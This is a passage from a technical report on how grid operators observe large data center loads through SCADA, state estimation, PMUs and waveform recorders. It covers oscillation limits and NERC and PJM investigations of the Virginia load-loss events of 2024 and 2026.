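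| Reading sent to PJM | Longest time between scans | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|
| Lines to other balancing areas (main meter) | 4 seconds | 2% |
| Lines between PJM's control zones (main meter) | 4 seconds, preferably 2 | 2% |
| Power plant output, for dispatch | 10 seconds | 2% |
| General telemetry | 10 seconds | 5% |

A data center's load presumably counts as general telemetry, unless its connection agreement sets a stricter rule. PJM scheduled a vote in May 2026 on changes to the manual, but they didn't include changes to the scan rates, according to its *Executive Summary Manual Changes* (2026).

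Control rooms scan most often for the data they use to calculate area control error (ACE), a balancing authority's running measure of its surplus or shortage of power. NERC's reliability standard *Balancing Authority Control* allows up to six seconds between these scans. PJM uses two-second data for ACE and ten-second data to monitor grid security.

If the RTU updates every two seconds, the utility polls it every four and PJM takes a new value every ten, a change could take up to 16 seconds to reach PJM, plus transmission time. In its manual, PJM encourages short delays but sets no limit.

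### Deadbands, time stamps and stale values

To save communications capacity, the RTU in many systems sends a new value only when the reading has changed by more than a set amount, called the deadband. Some operators prescribe deadbands, as AEMO's *Power System Operation Procedure* (2019) does for Western Australia.

With a 5 MW deadband and a last report of 200 MW, the display stays at 200 MW until the load falls below 195 MW or rises above 205 MW. At 1.5 kW per GPU, a data center could switch on 2,000 GPUs, or 3 MW, without changing the number on the screen. A flat line in archived SCADA data therefore doesn't prove that the load was constant.

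Breaker positions also reach PJM only when they change. PJM requires a full check every 30 minutes, which would catch any change the normal messages missed.

Some RTUs attach the time of measurement to a reading, while others send only the value and the control room's computer records when it arrived. The basic DNP3 formats that PJM requires on its direct links, which mostly serve power plants, include a quality flag but no time stamp. Without time stamps, if two breakers open a second apart, a four-second scan may deliver both changes together, and the operator can't tell which opened first.

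When a link fails, the screen may keep showing the last value it received. PJM therefore requires a quality code with each reading and sorts these codes into four groups: good, manually substituted, telemetry failure and suspect. The codes don't help if a faulty server sends zeros marked as good. PJM warns that a single scan of such data can set off many alarms and disrupt other control-room software.

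Operators also have rules for longer losses of data. AEMO's *Standard for Power System Data Communications* counts a loss of good-quality data for more than 60 seconds as a critical outage, with some exceptions. If a transmission owner's main link to PJM fails, the owner can upload snapshots of its readings as files, but PJM reads these no more than once every five minutes.

Some of the values on control room screens are calculated or estimated rather than measured. ERCOT's data-exchange handbook (2022) has separate categories for telemetered, calculated, manually entered and state-estimated values.

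### How state estimation fills the gaps

ERCOT's *State Estimator Standards* (2006) describes state estimation as a way to combine telemetry with a model of the grid, filter out measurement noise and detect gross errors. State estimation can also reveal a load that has no working meter.

Consider a substation where three transmission lines meet and a transformer feeds a data center. The transformer has no reading, but the lines do:

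- Line A brings in 180 MW.
- Line B brings in 140 MW.
- Line C carries away 90 MW.

Nearly all the power that enters the substation also leaves it, so the data center must be drawing 180 + 140 − 90 = 230 MW. If each reading could be wrong by 5 percent, the errors could be 9, 7 and 4.5 MW. Together these would come to about 12 MW if they are independent, and 20.5 MW in the worst case.

If the utility adds a meter at the transformer and it reads 236 MW, that is 6 MW above the earlier figure of 230 MW for the load. Since each figure has an error of about 12 MW, the best estimate is roughly halfway between them, at 233 MW.

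An EMS does the same thing for thousands of readings at once. It looks for the set of voltages and angles across the grid that best fits all the readings, by minimising

J = Σ [(zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ]²

Here zᵢ is a reading, σᵢ is its typical error, and x is the set of voltages and angles. The network model gives hᵢ(x), the value the reading should have if x is correct. Dividing by σᵢ gives accurate instruments more influence. ERCOT also puts less confidence in readings that arrive without a good quality code, according to its *State Estimator and Telemetry Standards* (2017).

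A reading that differs from its estimated value by much more than its typical error is probably bad. If the new transformer meter showed 0 MW while the lines still implied 230 MW, the four readings alone couldn't identify the faulty one, because an error in any of them could explain the mismatch. But if meters at the far ends of the three lines agreed with the readings at the substation, the transformer meter would most likely be at fault.

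This makes it hard for a customer to hide a large load by corrupting one SCADA reading, but a small load is easier to hide. ERCOT's 2017 standards call for action when the flows around a substation's connection point are out of balance by more than 5 MW or 5 percent of the largest connected line's normal rating, whichever is greater. If that line is rated at 400 MW, the threshold is 20 MW, enough to power about 13,000 GPUs.

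PJM already compares the settlement (billing) data that its members submit with flows from its state estimator to check whether the data are reasonable (Nice, 2026, *Manual 01*). PJM has no direct access to the revenue meters. The check may not cover an individual data center, because the data from a fully metered region consist of hourly flows on its boundary lines and the output of its generators. The estimator also depends largely on telemetry from the same transmission owners, so it isn't a fully independent check on them.

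### Dedicated and shared connections

A campus connected directly to the transmission system can appear in the EMS as a separate load with its own power readings and breaker positions. ERCOT's *Telemetry Standards* (2014) require utilities to report the status of every breaker and switch that connects or disconnects a load in ERCOT's model.

Smaller data centers often share a distribution substation with other customers. Suppose one substation supplies two 20 MW data centers, a hospital and several thousand homes, with a combined demand of 90 MW. The transmission control room may receive only the 90 MW total. That total would fall to 70 MW whether one data center switched to its own generators or the utility moved homes using 20 MW to a neighbouring substation.

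The local utility may be able to tell these apart if it has a reading for each distribution line and the data center has its own line. An RTO is less likely to have that detail. PJM's metering rules, for example, generally apply to generation and transmission, not distribution.

If fifty 20 MW data centers disconnected from the grid at once, PJM would lose 1,000 MW of load. ACE would show a sudden surplus of power, but the drop in load would be spread across dozens of substation totals. Operators would probably need the local utilities' records to work out which customers had disconnected.

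A list of large customers would help operators connect these readings to particular sites. In July 2026, PJM announced plans for a registry of data centers and other large users whose power it may curtail in a shortage (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). The proposal counts a site as large if it uses at least 50 MW, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*. The 20 MW sites in this example would fall below that threshold.

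### What operators can infer

On a dedicated connection, SCADA gives a far more detailed history than the revenue meter. If a campus raises its load from 200 to 350 MW over 15 minutes, a ten-second scan gives 90 readings of the ramp. A 30-second pause for a checkpoint would show up in about three readings, while the revenue meter would record only a small dip in its 15-minute average.

Breaker positions help explain a sudden drop in load. If the load falls to zero and the site's main breaker has opened, the campus has lost its grid connection. If the load falls from 200 to 10 MW with the breaker closed, the computers may have stopped or the site may have transferred its load. A nearby line outage at about the same time would suggest a transfer, but the operator would have to call the data center to be sure.

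Scans taken every ten seconds can also miss brief events. A three-second drop has a 30 percent chance of coinciding with a scan. Even the slowest typical training cycles are too fast for these scans to capture.

On-site generation can hide part of a campus's load from SCADA, just as it does from the revenue meter. If 200 MW of on-site generators fail while the computers keep running, the grid suddenly has to supply 200 MW of load that the reading at the grid connection had not included. Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers* lists as an open question what telemetry PJM needs to monitor loads located with generators.

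### The gaps that NERC found

A 2025 white paper by NERC's large-load task force listed "Large Load Observability and Data Risks" as a risk category, according to the American Public Power Association. That September, NERC's *Large Load Interconnection, Study, Commissioning, and Operations* (2025) warned the industry about several disturbances, most of them in 2024 or 2025, in which more than 1,000 MW of large loads unexpectedly disconnected from the grid.

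NERC then asked grid companies how well prepared they were. Felter's *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations* summarises the problems they reported, including poor visibility of large loads, no direct contact with the loads' owners and little equipment to record disturbances. Many companies also had no procedures specific to large loads, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026).

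SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC evaluated 33,282 MW of operating data-center load, and that grid models couldn't predict how 25,504 MW of it, or 77 percent, would behave in a disturbance. This widely reported figure doesn't measure how much of the load control rooms can see. An operator can have an accurate reading of a campus's demand and still not know whether the campus will stay connected after a lightning strike.

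In May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. It advises transmission owners to test each new site's SCADA readings before connecting the site, and to confirm afterwards that all parties have consistent data. It also advises control rooms to set up direct communication with data centers. Companies had to respond to the alert, but NERC can't penalize them for not following the advice.

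Better communication will help most when operators have time to act on it. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says the load losses and power swings behind the alert happen within seconds, leaving little or no room for a real-time response.

The alert also advises grid planners to ask what each facility will be used for, such as AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining, and in what proportions. It recommends a new reliability review if a site's use changes significantly, for example from mining to AI training. Utilities that follow this advice will have a record of how customers say they use their facilities.

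## What do phasor units and waveform recorders show?

Phasor measurement units (PMUs) and waveform recorders can follow changes that are too fast for SCADA. A PMU should accurately track the main cycle of a typical AI training run, because that cycle repeats about once a second or more slowly. But PMUs understate the size of faster oscillations and can show them at the wrong frequency, so engineers need waveform recordings to measure those. The best-documented fast oscillations from data centers came from power electronics, not from AI training.

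### From samples to phasors

To find the size and angle of a voltage or current, a PMU multiplies its samples by two reference waves at the grid frequency and averages each product over a short window. For the wave √2·X·cos(2πf₀t + φ), the two averages are:

average of samples × √2·cos(2πf₀t) = X cos φ

average of samples × −√2·sin(2πf₀t) = X sin φ

If the averages are 80 kV and 60 kV, the size X is √(80² + 60²) = 100 kV and the angle φ is about 37 degrees.

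Averaging removes noise and other unwanted frequencies, but it also weakens real oscillations. Suppose a load makes the size of the current rise and fall ten times a second. That is mathematically the same as a steady 60 Hz wave plus two smaller waves, called sidebands, at 50 and 70 Hz. If the oscillation has frequency Δf and relative size k, then:

(1 + k cos 2πΔft) cos 2πf₀t = cos 2πf₀t + (k/2) cos 2π(f₀ + Δf)t + (k/2) cos 2π(f₀ − Δf)t

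The PMU's filter keeps frequencies close to 60 Hz and suppresses those further away. A faster oscillation has sidebands further from 60 Hz, so the filter removes more of it. Revenue meters also smooth out fast swings, but they average over minutes rather than the hundredths or tenths of a second a PMU uses.

Such sidebands appeared in a working Meta data center in 2017, when currents and voltages oscillated at 49 and 71 Hz, according to *Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads* (Fan, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2026). Both frequencies are 11 Hz from 60 Hz, so Fan and colleagues infer that the site's power oscillated at 11 Hz. Shah, in *Data Center Power System Architectures and Modeling Considerations*, dates the problem to 2018 and says it was resolved in 2020.

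### P-class and M-class filters

The international standard for PMUs defines two classes. P-class units respond quickly, while M-class units better reject interference from other frequencies. At 30 or more reports a second, the standard requires the combined error in size and angle to stay within 3 percent for oscillations up to 2 Hz in P-class units and 5 Hz in M-class units. Reporting more often doesn't widen these ranges, although some manufacturers state a wider range for their own products.

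The standard's reference P-class filter covers about two cycles of the grid wave and gives the most weight to samples in the middle. The share of an oscillation that it preserves is approximately

[sin(πΔf/60) / (πΔf/60)]²

This works out at 99.9 percent for a 1 Hz oscillation, 91 percent at 10 Hz and 68 percent at 20 Hz.

The reference M-class filter covers more cycles, about 19 at 30 reports a second, 10 at 60 and 4 at 120. The longer windows help suppress oscillations that would otherwise appear at a false frequency in the output. Chatterjee and colleagues found that this filter removes nearly 40 percent of a 10 Hz oscillation at 30 reports a second, about 10 percent at 60, and almost nothing at 120.

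They also tested a commercial PMU by feeding it waveforms from a simulator. The table combines those results with their simulation of a 20 Hz oscillation.

| Oscillation | Test | Result at 30 reports a second | Result at 60 reports a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | Commercial PMU | Preserved in both classes | Preserved in both classes |
| 8 Hz | Commercial PMU | Minimal loss in P-class, more in M-class | 9% lost in both classes |
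| 15 Hz | Commercial PMU | Not visible | Noticeable loss, larger in M-class |
| 20 Hz | Simulated M-class reference filter | Not simulated | About 80% lost |
| 27 Hz | Commercial PMU | Not visible | 72% lost in P-class, nearly 100% in M-class |

An analyst who knew how much of an oscillation a PMU removes at each frequency could correct its readings. In the 27 Hz test, the P-class setting preserved 28 percent of the oscillation, so a reading of 7 MW would mean a true swing of 25 MW. But manufacturers usually keep their filters secret. An analyst who assumed the reference P-class filter, which preserves about 49 percent at 27 Hz, would estimate 14 MW. Laboratory tests of the same model can supply better correction factors, but no correction can recover an oscillation that the filter has almost entirely removed.

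A PMU may show an oscillation at the right frequency but with much too small an amplitude, even when that frequency is below the Nyquist limit of half the reporting rate. In *PMU Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, 2026), a webinar participant proposed a quarter of the reporting rate as a more practical limit, which is 7.5 Hz for a PMU that reports 30 times a second. Another participant described a monitoring system that consistently detects oscillations at 11 Hz but can't estimate their true amplitude.

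### The 23 Hz oscillation in Texas

In October 2024, ERCOT's PMU data showed the wrong frequency, and apparently the wrong size, for an oscillation at a large cryptocurrency mine. The mine had increased its consumption to around 330 MW over the previous week. On 25 October, its load fell by about 300 MW within a single telemetry scan. According to Fan and colleagues, several of whom work at ERCOT, the PMU data showed no grid fault beforehand but showed the mine's power oscillating at 7.5 Hz, with a peak-to-trough swing of 25 MW.

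A digital fault recorder (DFR) later showed that the true frequency was about 23 Hz. The PMU reported only 30 times a second, too slowly to capture 23 Hz, so aliasing made the oscillation appear at 7.5 Hz. At that reporting rate, a 7.5 Hz reading could come from a true frequency of 7.5, 22.5, 37.5 or 52.5 Hz. The recorder's measurement matches 22.5 Hz, allowing for rounding. A PMU that reported 60 times a second could have shown the true frequency but would still have understated the oscillation's size.

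The recorder showed a swing of 50 MW, twice the PMU's figure of 25 MW. Filtering probably explains much of the difference, since the standard's P-class filter would reduce a 50 MW swing at 23 Hz to about 30 MW. The oscillation may also have changed in size, since the two measurements come from different days. Fan and colleagues date the 50 MW recording to 1 November, when the mine's operator was running tests, while *Large Loads and Their Impact on the Grid* (Meier, 2025) dates it to 28 October. A presentation by Chatterjee and colleagues gives the PMU's figure as 15 to 20 MW.

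The sources also give different speeds for the recorder. ERCOT's account gives 20 samples per cycle, which is 20 × 60 = 1,200 samples a second on a 60 Hz grid. The PNNL report converts this to about 120 a second, which appears to be an error. A 23 Hz oscillation has sidebands at 37 and 83 Hz, and a recorder taking 120 samples a second couldn't correctly represent the 83 Hz sideband, because its limit would be 60 Hz.

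Meier says ERCOT had already observed a swing of about 40 MW in September, when the mine was using more than 300 MW. SCADA was too slow to capture the oscillation. Meier identifies old firmware on some of the equipment as the root cause. The operator limited the load until it had updated the firmware.

Fan and colleagues propose that the oscillation arises in the mine's power supplies. Each power supply converts alternating current to direct current and stores a small amount of energy in a capacitor. When the computers draw more power, the capacitor's voltage falls and a controller increases the current from the grid. The extra current slightly lowers the grid voltage, which reduces the power delivered and makes the controller respond again. With the wrong settings and a high enough load, these corrections can keep the power oscillating.

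In the simplified model, the strength of this feedback grows with the square of the current, so cutting the load from 320 to 240 MW reduces it to (240/320)², or 56 percent, of its previous value. The detailed simulation oscillated at 320 MW but not at 240 MW, and reproduced the 23 Hz frequency and the 50 MW swing. But the simulated controller had been deliberately adjusted to match the event, so the result shows that this mechanism could have caused the oscillation but doesn't prove that it did.

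### Two cases in Virginia

Dominion Energy found a different problem at a data center in its territory, where the oscillation was clearer in the grid voltage than in the power. The voltage on the 115 kV network oscillated at about 14.7 Hz, with a peak-to-trough swing of 4 percent. The oscillation emerged when four nearby hydroelectric units reduced their output. According to Fan and colleagues, measurements pointed to the data center's uninterruptible power supplies as the source.

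Mishra (2025), in *Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center*, attributes the oscillations to an unwanted interaction between controllers and the grid. Controllers tuned for normal grid conditions can respond erratically when those conditions change. According to IEEE's *Unforeseen Data Center Oscillations in Dominion Energy's Grid* (2025), Dominion's engineers analysed several months of PMU data, and an unrelated grid disturbance helped reveal behaviour they couldn't otherwise have observed.

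The second case involved much slower swings. In July 2025, Dominion noticed power on a 230 kV line swinging by 10 to 15 MW, shortly after another line had gone out of service. The swings repeatedly set off alarms that the line had reached 90 percent of its thermal rating. Engineers first suspected that the outage had made the grid unstable.

Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced the swings to a data center rated at 100 MW. Its power varied at 0.4 Hz, or once every 2.5 seconds, and had done so before the outage. The outage made the swings more obvious by forcing the area's whole supply onto one line. The data center's load also happened to be unusually steady just before the line failed, which made the outage look like the cause.

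About a year of PMU data showed that the site's behaviour changed several times:

- From mid-June to early September 2024, soon after the site started up, its load cycled at 0.7 Hz. This pattern never returned.
- A 0.2 Hz pattern was the most common over the year. Its frequency drifted in December 2024 but was steady in 2025.
- The 0.4 Hz pattern appeared nearly a year after the site started up.

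Each pattern lasted at least several days. Mishra and colleagues describe the swings only as the data center's normal load cycle and don't identify the workload, so the record isn't evidence that the site was training AI. All three frequencies do fall within the 0.1 to 1 Hz range typical of training cycles, and a change of pattern after several days could mean that one long job had replaced another.

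The other two cases are even weaker evidence of training. The Texas site mined cryptocurrency, and investigators attributed the Virginia voltage oscillation to backup power equipment. Both oscillations arose from how the sites' electronics interacted with the grid, regardless of what the computers were calculating.

### What recordings of AI training show

Chatterjee and colleagues reproduce a real AI load profile from a white paper by NERC's large-load task force. The profile has smaller, faster variations on top of the slow training cycle. The utility American Electric Power has reported similar profiles.

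Very few public load profiles come from actual facilities rather than test rigs, according to one participant in Chatterjee's webinar. Another participant pointed to an MIT dataset that labels GPU power draw by the type of AI job. Those measurements help explain how the chips behave, but the load at a delivery point also includes cooling, batteries and any other jobs running.

A PMU should capture the slow part of a training profile well. A PMU that reports 60 times a second gives 60 readings per cycle for a load that swings at 1 Hz, and even the slower-responding M-class filter barely changes the size of the swing. A cycle with sharp edges contains harmonics, which are smaller oscillations at multiples of the main frequency. For a 0.4 Hz cycle, the first 12 harmonics fall below 5 Hz, so an M-class PMU would preserve much of the cycle's shape.

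The PMU would blur the sharpest edges and weaken the faster variations within the computing phase. A waveform recorder would keep both. Neither instrument could show whether the computers were training a model or repeating some other calculation with similar timing.

### Proposed limits on oscillations

Grid companies are drafting limits on these swings mainly to protect power plants. The shaft between a turbine and its generator can twist back and forth at certain natural frequencies. If a data center's power draw oscillates at one of those frequencies, it can repeatedly stress the shafts of nearby generators until the metal weakens.

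*Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) explains how ERCOT calculates the power variation a generator can tolerate. ERCOT divides the largest repeated twisting force the shaft can withstand by the factor by which resonance amplifies the oscillation. If the shaft can withstand a force equal to 10 percent of its rating and resonance amplifies the oscillation tenfold, the power at the generator's terminals can vary continuously by only 1 percent, or 1 MW for a 100 MW generator.

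ERCOT then calculates how large a power swing at the data center would cause that variation at the generator. If one data center used the whole allowance, a second at the same location would have to keep its power almost flat. But generator owners often don't know exactly how much twisting their machines can withstand, and a software change can alter a data center's load.

The table lists four North American proposals, as Chatterjee and colleagues summarise them. AESO operates the grid in Alberta, and American Transmission Company (ATC) owns transmission lines in the American Midwest.

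| Company | Proposed limit | What a PMU can check |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | Repeated changes below 25 MW over any period shorter than 5 seconds; oscillations above 0.1 Hz no larger than 25 MW from peak to trough | Slow oscillations, up to about 5 Hz with an M-class unit |
| ERCOT | No repeated changes of more than 10 MW within any 5 seconds | Slow changes, but not reliably fast ones |
| AESO | Variation below 16 kW in every 100 milliseconds; fast oscillations within ±160 kW | Probably neither limit |
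| PSEG Long Island | From 1 to 5 Hz, 10 MW in any two neighbouring frequency bands and 20 MW in total; from 5 to 55 Hz, 3.5 MW in any two neighbouring bands | The lower range in principle, but the rules require waveform data |

A PMU's filtering makes fast oscillations look smaller, so a reading above a limit is good evidence of a violation, but a reading below it doesn't prove compliance. In the Texas case, even the weakened 25 MW reading was well above the 10 MW limit that ERCOT now proposes. But an 80 MW swing at 27 Hz could appear as about 22 MW on the P-class PMU that Chatterjee and colleagues tested, and seem to meet ATC's 25 MW limit.

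They demonstrated the same problem with PSEG Long Island's rule, which splits the power signal into narrow frequency bands and averages the result over time. They simulated a 20 Hz oscillation of 4.8 MW, measured from its midpoint to its peak. Waveform data showed that it exceeded the 3.5 MW limit, but data from a simulated P-class PMU did not, even at 120 reports a second. The reference filter would reduce the oscillation to about 3.3 MW. At 1 Hz, the two methods gave essentially identical results.

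AESO's limits are so small that a PMU would have difficulty measuring them even without the filtering problem. On a 500 MW campus, 160 kW is 0.03 percent of the load, while the PMU standard permits an error of 1 percent in steady conditions. A PMU can measure changes more accurately than absolute values, but the standard doesn't guarantee accuracy for changes this small.

If these limits take effect, they could also make training harder to see. The 67 MW swing estimated earlier for 100,000 GPUs working in step is far above ERCOT's 10 MW limit. An operator would have to smooth that load with batteries, software or other equipment, so less of the training cycle would reach the grid. PSEG Long Island's two frequency ranges start at 1 Hz, so they don't directly cover most training cycles, but they could still cover their harmonics.

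ERCOT's limit on power swings was still a proposal in April 2026. ERCOT planned to submit the rule change in the second quarter of that year, according to *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement* (2026). ERCOT's *LEL SSO Power Variation Consideration* (2026) warns that even a modest increase in the permitted swing would affect generators over a much larger area.

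### Recording waveforms continuously

In May 2025, ERCOT announced that it would begin requiring PMUs and fault recorders at sites with a peak demand of at least 75 MW (ERCOT, 2025). It has since said that monitoring some oscillations may require PMUs that report more than 30 times a second.

Fault recorders usually save data only when something triggers them, such as a sudden drop in voltage. A steady oscillation may never reach the trigger level, so ERCOT is considering additional triggers for oscillating loads. Chatterjee said in the webinar that such triggers are usually difficult to set up.

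Continuous recording needs no trigger but produces far more data. Dominion tested it at 66 substations with 16 samples per cycle, or 960 a second. Chatterjee and colleagues report that this generated about 3.9 terabytes (TB) a day, an average of 59 gigabytes (GB) per substation. Transferring the data to central servers took several hours, even over gigabit-per-second links. A single such link would need almost nine hours to transfer one day's data.

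Monitoring one data center would produce much less data. At the same sampling rate, recording three voltages and three currents at a single delivery point would produce about 2 GB a day, assuming four bytes per sample. A year of recordings would take up roughly 0.7 TB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A grid company would struggle to stream waveforms from every substation, but storing them for a few large sites would be fairly cheap.

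A growing alternative is to process the waveforms in the substation. A local computer calculates the power from the voltage and current, separates it into frequency bands, and measures the size and duration of each oscillation. It sends only the results to the control room over existing communication links. It can also save the original waveform when an oscillation exceeds a chosen size or duration.

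This works well for enforcing limits, but the settings determine what data is kept for later investigation. If the computer saves waveforms only when a site breaks the rules, it may save none from a training run with well-smoothed power. An investigator would then have to rely on the summaries, and couldn't check a frequency against the original samples or search them for a pattern that the software wasn't designed to detect.

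## What did the records show when data centers dropped off the grid?

Three times since July 2024, a disturbance on Virginia's transmission system has led data centers to drop off the grid together, cutting demand by about 1,500 to 3,800 MW each time. Grid records showed the time and size of these drops fairly well, but NERC had to ask the data centers' owners what caused the first one. The computers presumably kept running, because the sites switched to their own batteries and generators.

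### Six faults in 82 seconds

The first event began at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, when a lightning arrester, which diverts surges to the ground, failed on a 230 kV line. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, this caused a permanent fault, a short circuit that remains until a crew repairs it.

The line's protection cut off the fault within 42 milliseconds (ms). Many faults are temporary, such as those caused by lightning, so utilities often program circuit breakers to close again automatically. The breakers at each end of this line closed again three times. Because the short circuit was still there, each closing caused a new fault and another voltage dip at nearby data centers.

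| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first | Cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Arrester fails | 42 ms |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both ends reclose together | 66 ms |
| 3 | 15.9 | End A recloses a second time | 58 ms |
| 4 | 21.3 | End B recloses a second time | 50 ms |
| 5 | 76.2 | End A recloses a third time | 66 ms |
| 6 | 81.7 | End B recloses a third time | 59 ms |

During the dips, the voltage in the affected area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. The six dips lasted a third of a second in total, so SCADA scans several seconds apart would probably have missed them. NERC's times are precise to the millisecond and presumably come from waveform recorders.

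About 1,500 MW of load dropped off the grid, all of it from data centers. The customers' own protection and controls disconnected it, not the utility's equipment. About 1,260 MW, or 84 percent, disconnected at the third dip and stayed off for hours.

With less demand to meet, generators across the eastern United States and Canada briefly sped up. Grid frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Lightly loaded lines also tend to run at a higher voltage, and local voltage reached 7 percent above normal. Operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage when connected.

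*Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), a presentation by a NERC analyst, reports that the loss was spread across about 60 load points served by 25 to 30 substations. Individual losses ranged from 2 to 85 MW and averaged about 25 MW. No single campus accounted for much of the total; the event was large because so many sites responded to the same dips in the same way.

### How backup systems respond to a dip

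NERC identified three main patterns in how the load left and returned, each produced by a different backup arrangement.

Most uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) use batteries. Some data centers have central units of 2 to 5 MW each, while others put units of 3 to 4 kW in the server racks. When the grid voltage dips, the batteries take over at once. The voltage usually recovers within milliseconds, and the UPS then moves the load back to the grid. A recorder on the grid side would show a short drop in load.

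A rotary UPS stores energy in a spinning flywheel. When the voltage dips, the flywheel drives a generator until a diesel engine starts and takes over. The load doesn't return to the grid quickly, and staff typically have to transfer it back by hand.

Some sites with battery systems have a control that counts voltage disturbances. Typically, if three occur within a minute, the control moves the site to backup power and keeps it there until staff reconnect it to the grid. This protects the computers from a supply that seems unreliable.

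| Backup arrangement | When the load leaves | When it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Battery UPS | At each dip | Soon after the voltage recovers |
| Rotary UPS | At the first dip | Usually after staff transfer it back |
| Battery UPS with a disturbance counter | Briefly at the first dips, then for longer at the third | After staff reconnect it |

In July 2024, the third dip came 15.9 seconds after the first, well inside the one-minute window. NERC attributes most of the loss to these counters. It doesn't break down the other 240 MW or so, but some of that load may have been at sites with rotary systems.

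The counters and the line's reclosing sequence each worked as designed, but nobody had coordinated them. If more than a minute had passed before the third dip, a counter with the typical setting would have reached only two at that point. NERC therefore advises utilities to consider voltage-sensitive loads when choosing reclosing times.

### Why NERC had to ask the owners

Battery systems should have returned the load within moments, but Bauer notes that it didn't come back immediately. NERC's investigators couldn't explain the delay from the grid records alone. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told them on a call that sites "lock out" after a certain number of disturbances.

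Other explanations also fit the records. Staff might have chosen to stay on generators until the utility repaired the line, or the faults might have damaged equipment. A rotary UPS can also keep a site off the grid for hours, although it would normally disconnect the site at the first voltage dip. The utility's relays wouldn't be expected to log the cause, since they hadn't disconnected the customers.

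A precise recording of one site could still reveal something about its settings. If the site stayed connected after two dips and disconnected at the third, its counter was probably set to three. But the July 2024 recordings could show only that the counter's window was at least 15.9 seconds long. To learn that the window was typically a minute, an investigator would need the owner's settings or recordings of several events with differently spaced dips.

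Two months after publishing its review, NERC still didn't have this information for most sites. In slides for a Texas task force, Bauer (2025) said NERC needed to understand exactly how every facility responded. *Large Load Disturbance Events*, a report from ESIG, an association of power-system engineers, recommends high-resolution metering at each facility instead of only on the feeder that supplies it. Such metering would separate one site's response from its neighbours', but owners would still have to explain their settings.

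### The 2025 and 2026 events

The second Virginia event came on 17 February 2025. PJM puts the loss at about 1,500 MW, although other accounts give about 1,800 MW.

The third was the largest load transfer PJM had ever experienced. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a wire on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it, according to Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. That PJM presentation includes Dominion's preliminary findings, which give this sequence:

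| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line opens, recloses at once and opens again |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | Each end recloses and opens again |
| 07:56:33 | 2,970 MW of load leaves the grid |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | Each end recloses, opens and locks out |
| 07:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW leaves, and a capacitor bank disconnects |
| 07:57:54 to 07:58:14 | Two more capacitor banks disconnect |
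| 07:59:05 to 07:59:55 | Two reactors switch on to lower the voltage |

The reclosing attempts came about 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the first fault, almost exactly the same spacing as in 2024. A counter set to three dips in a minute would have reached its limit at 07:56:25. The first loss was recorded eight seconds later, and SCADA delays could explain the gap.

Judging from the timing, counters may have contributed again. PJM says only that the transfer was probably due to the data centers' ride-through performance, meaning how well they stay connected through a disturbance. The August presentation doesn't break down the loss by type of backup system.

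The customers transferred most of the load back within 30 minutes, whereas in 2024 it took hours. They may have changed their settings or procedures since then, or different sites may have been involved.

According to PJM, the second block of data centers transferred because of high voltage, unlike the first. The grid voltage had risen when the first 2,970 MW disappeared. Generators helped lower it by absorbing reactive power. In Dominion's examples, a nearby generator absorbed up to 266 MVAr and one further away absorbed up to 150 MVAr.

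But Dominion's timeline lists two more faults, 15 and 10 seconds before the second loss. The voltage dips they caused could have contributed to the loss, and the published times are too coarse to separate their effect from that of the high voltage. Recordings from the individual sites could show whether each one dropped off the grid during a dip or while the voltage was high.

Dominion also found that one data center had fed current back into the fault. That could mean some of the site's own equipment was still supplying power to the grid side, but the presentation doesn't explain how it happened.

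### What investigators found about the cause

The broken line and the lost load have separate causes. According to Dominion's preliminary finding, the line broke because workers hadn't tightened the bolts on a connection correctly, so the sleeve overheated. Dominion inspected the other bolts, X-rayed the sleeves on the line's remaining phases, and planned to complete a formal root-cause analysis in September 2026.

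The line's protection cleared each fault in two or three cycles (about 33 to 50 ms), as intended. At a PJM committee meeting in August, the chair, Emanuel Bernabeu, said the data centers were too sensitive to voltage and were disconnecting too early.

That conclusion is reasonable for the group as a whole, but it doesn't identify which settings caused which losses. PJM (2026) announced in November that it had proposed new ride-through rules to FERC. The announcement describes the cause of the July event only as a routine transmission disturbance and includes no new findings about individual sites.

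### Why the 2026 figures differ

The most common figure for the 2026 loss is about 3,800 MW, but there are several figures in the underlying records. The first four rows of the table come from readings before and after the event, and the last row is the sum of Dominion's two blocks.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load in PJM's whole region | 99,984 MW at 07:55:40 | 96,205 MW at 07:56:45 | Fell by 3,779 MW |
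| Load in Dominion's zone | 17,448 MW at 07:56 | 13,579 MW at 07:57 | Fell by 3,869 MW |
| PJM's area control error (ACE) | −246 MW at 07:55:45 | 3,928 MW at 07:56:45 | Rose by 4,174 MW |
| PJM's net exports | 2,119 MW at 07:56:15 | 5,304 MW at 07:56:45 | Rose by 3,185 MW |
| Dominion's two blocks of lost load | | | 2,970 + 1,099 = 4,069 MW |

PJM and Dominion don't reconcile these figures in their presentation, so the explanations that follow are mostly inference.

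PJM's load fell by 90 MW less than Dominion's. PJM's figure covers its whole region, and demand normally rises around 8 a.m. on a summer weekday. An increase of about 0.1 percent in demand outside Dominion's zone would account for the difference. The readings also cover slightly different periods.

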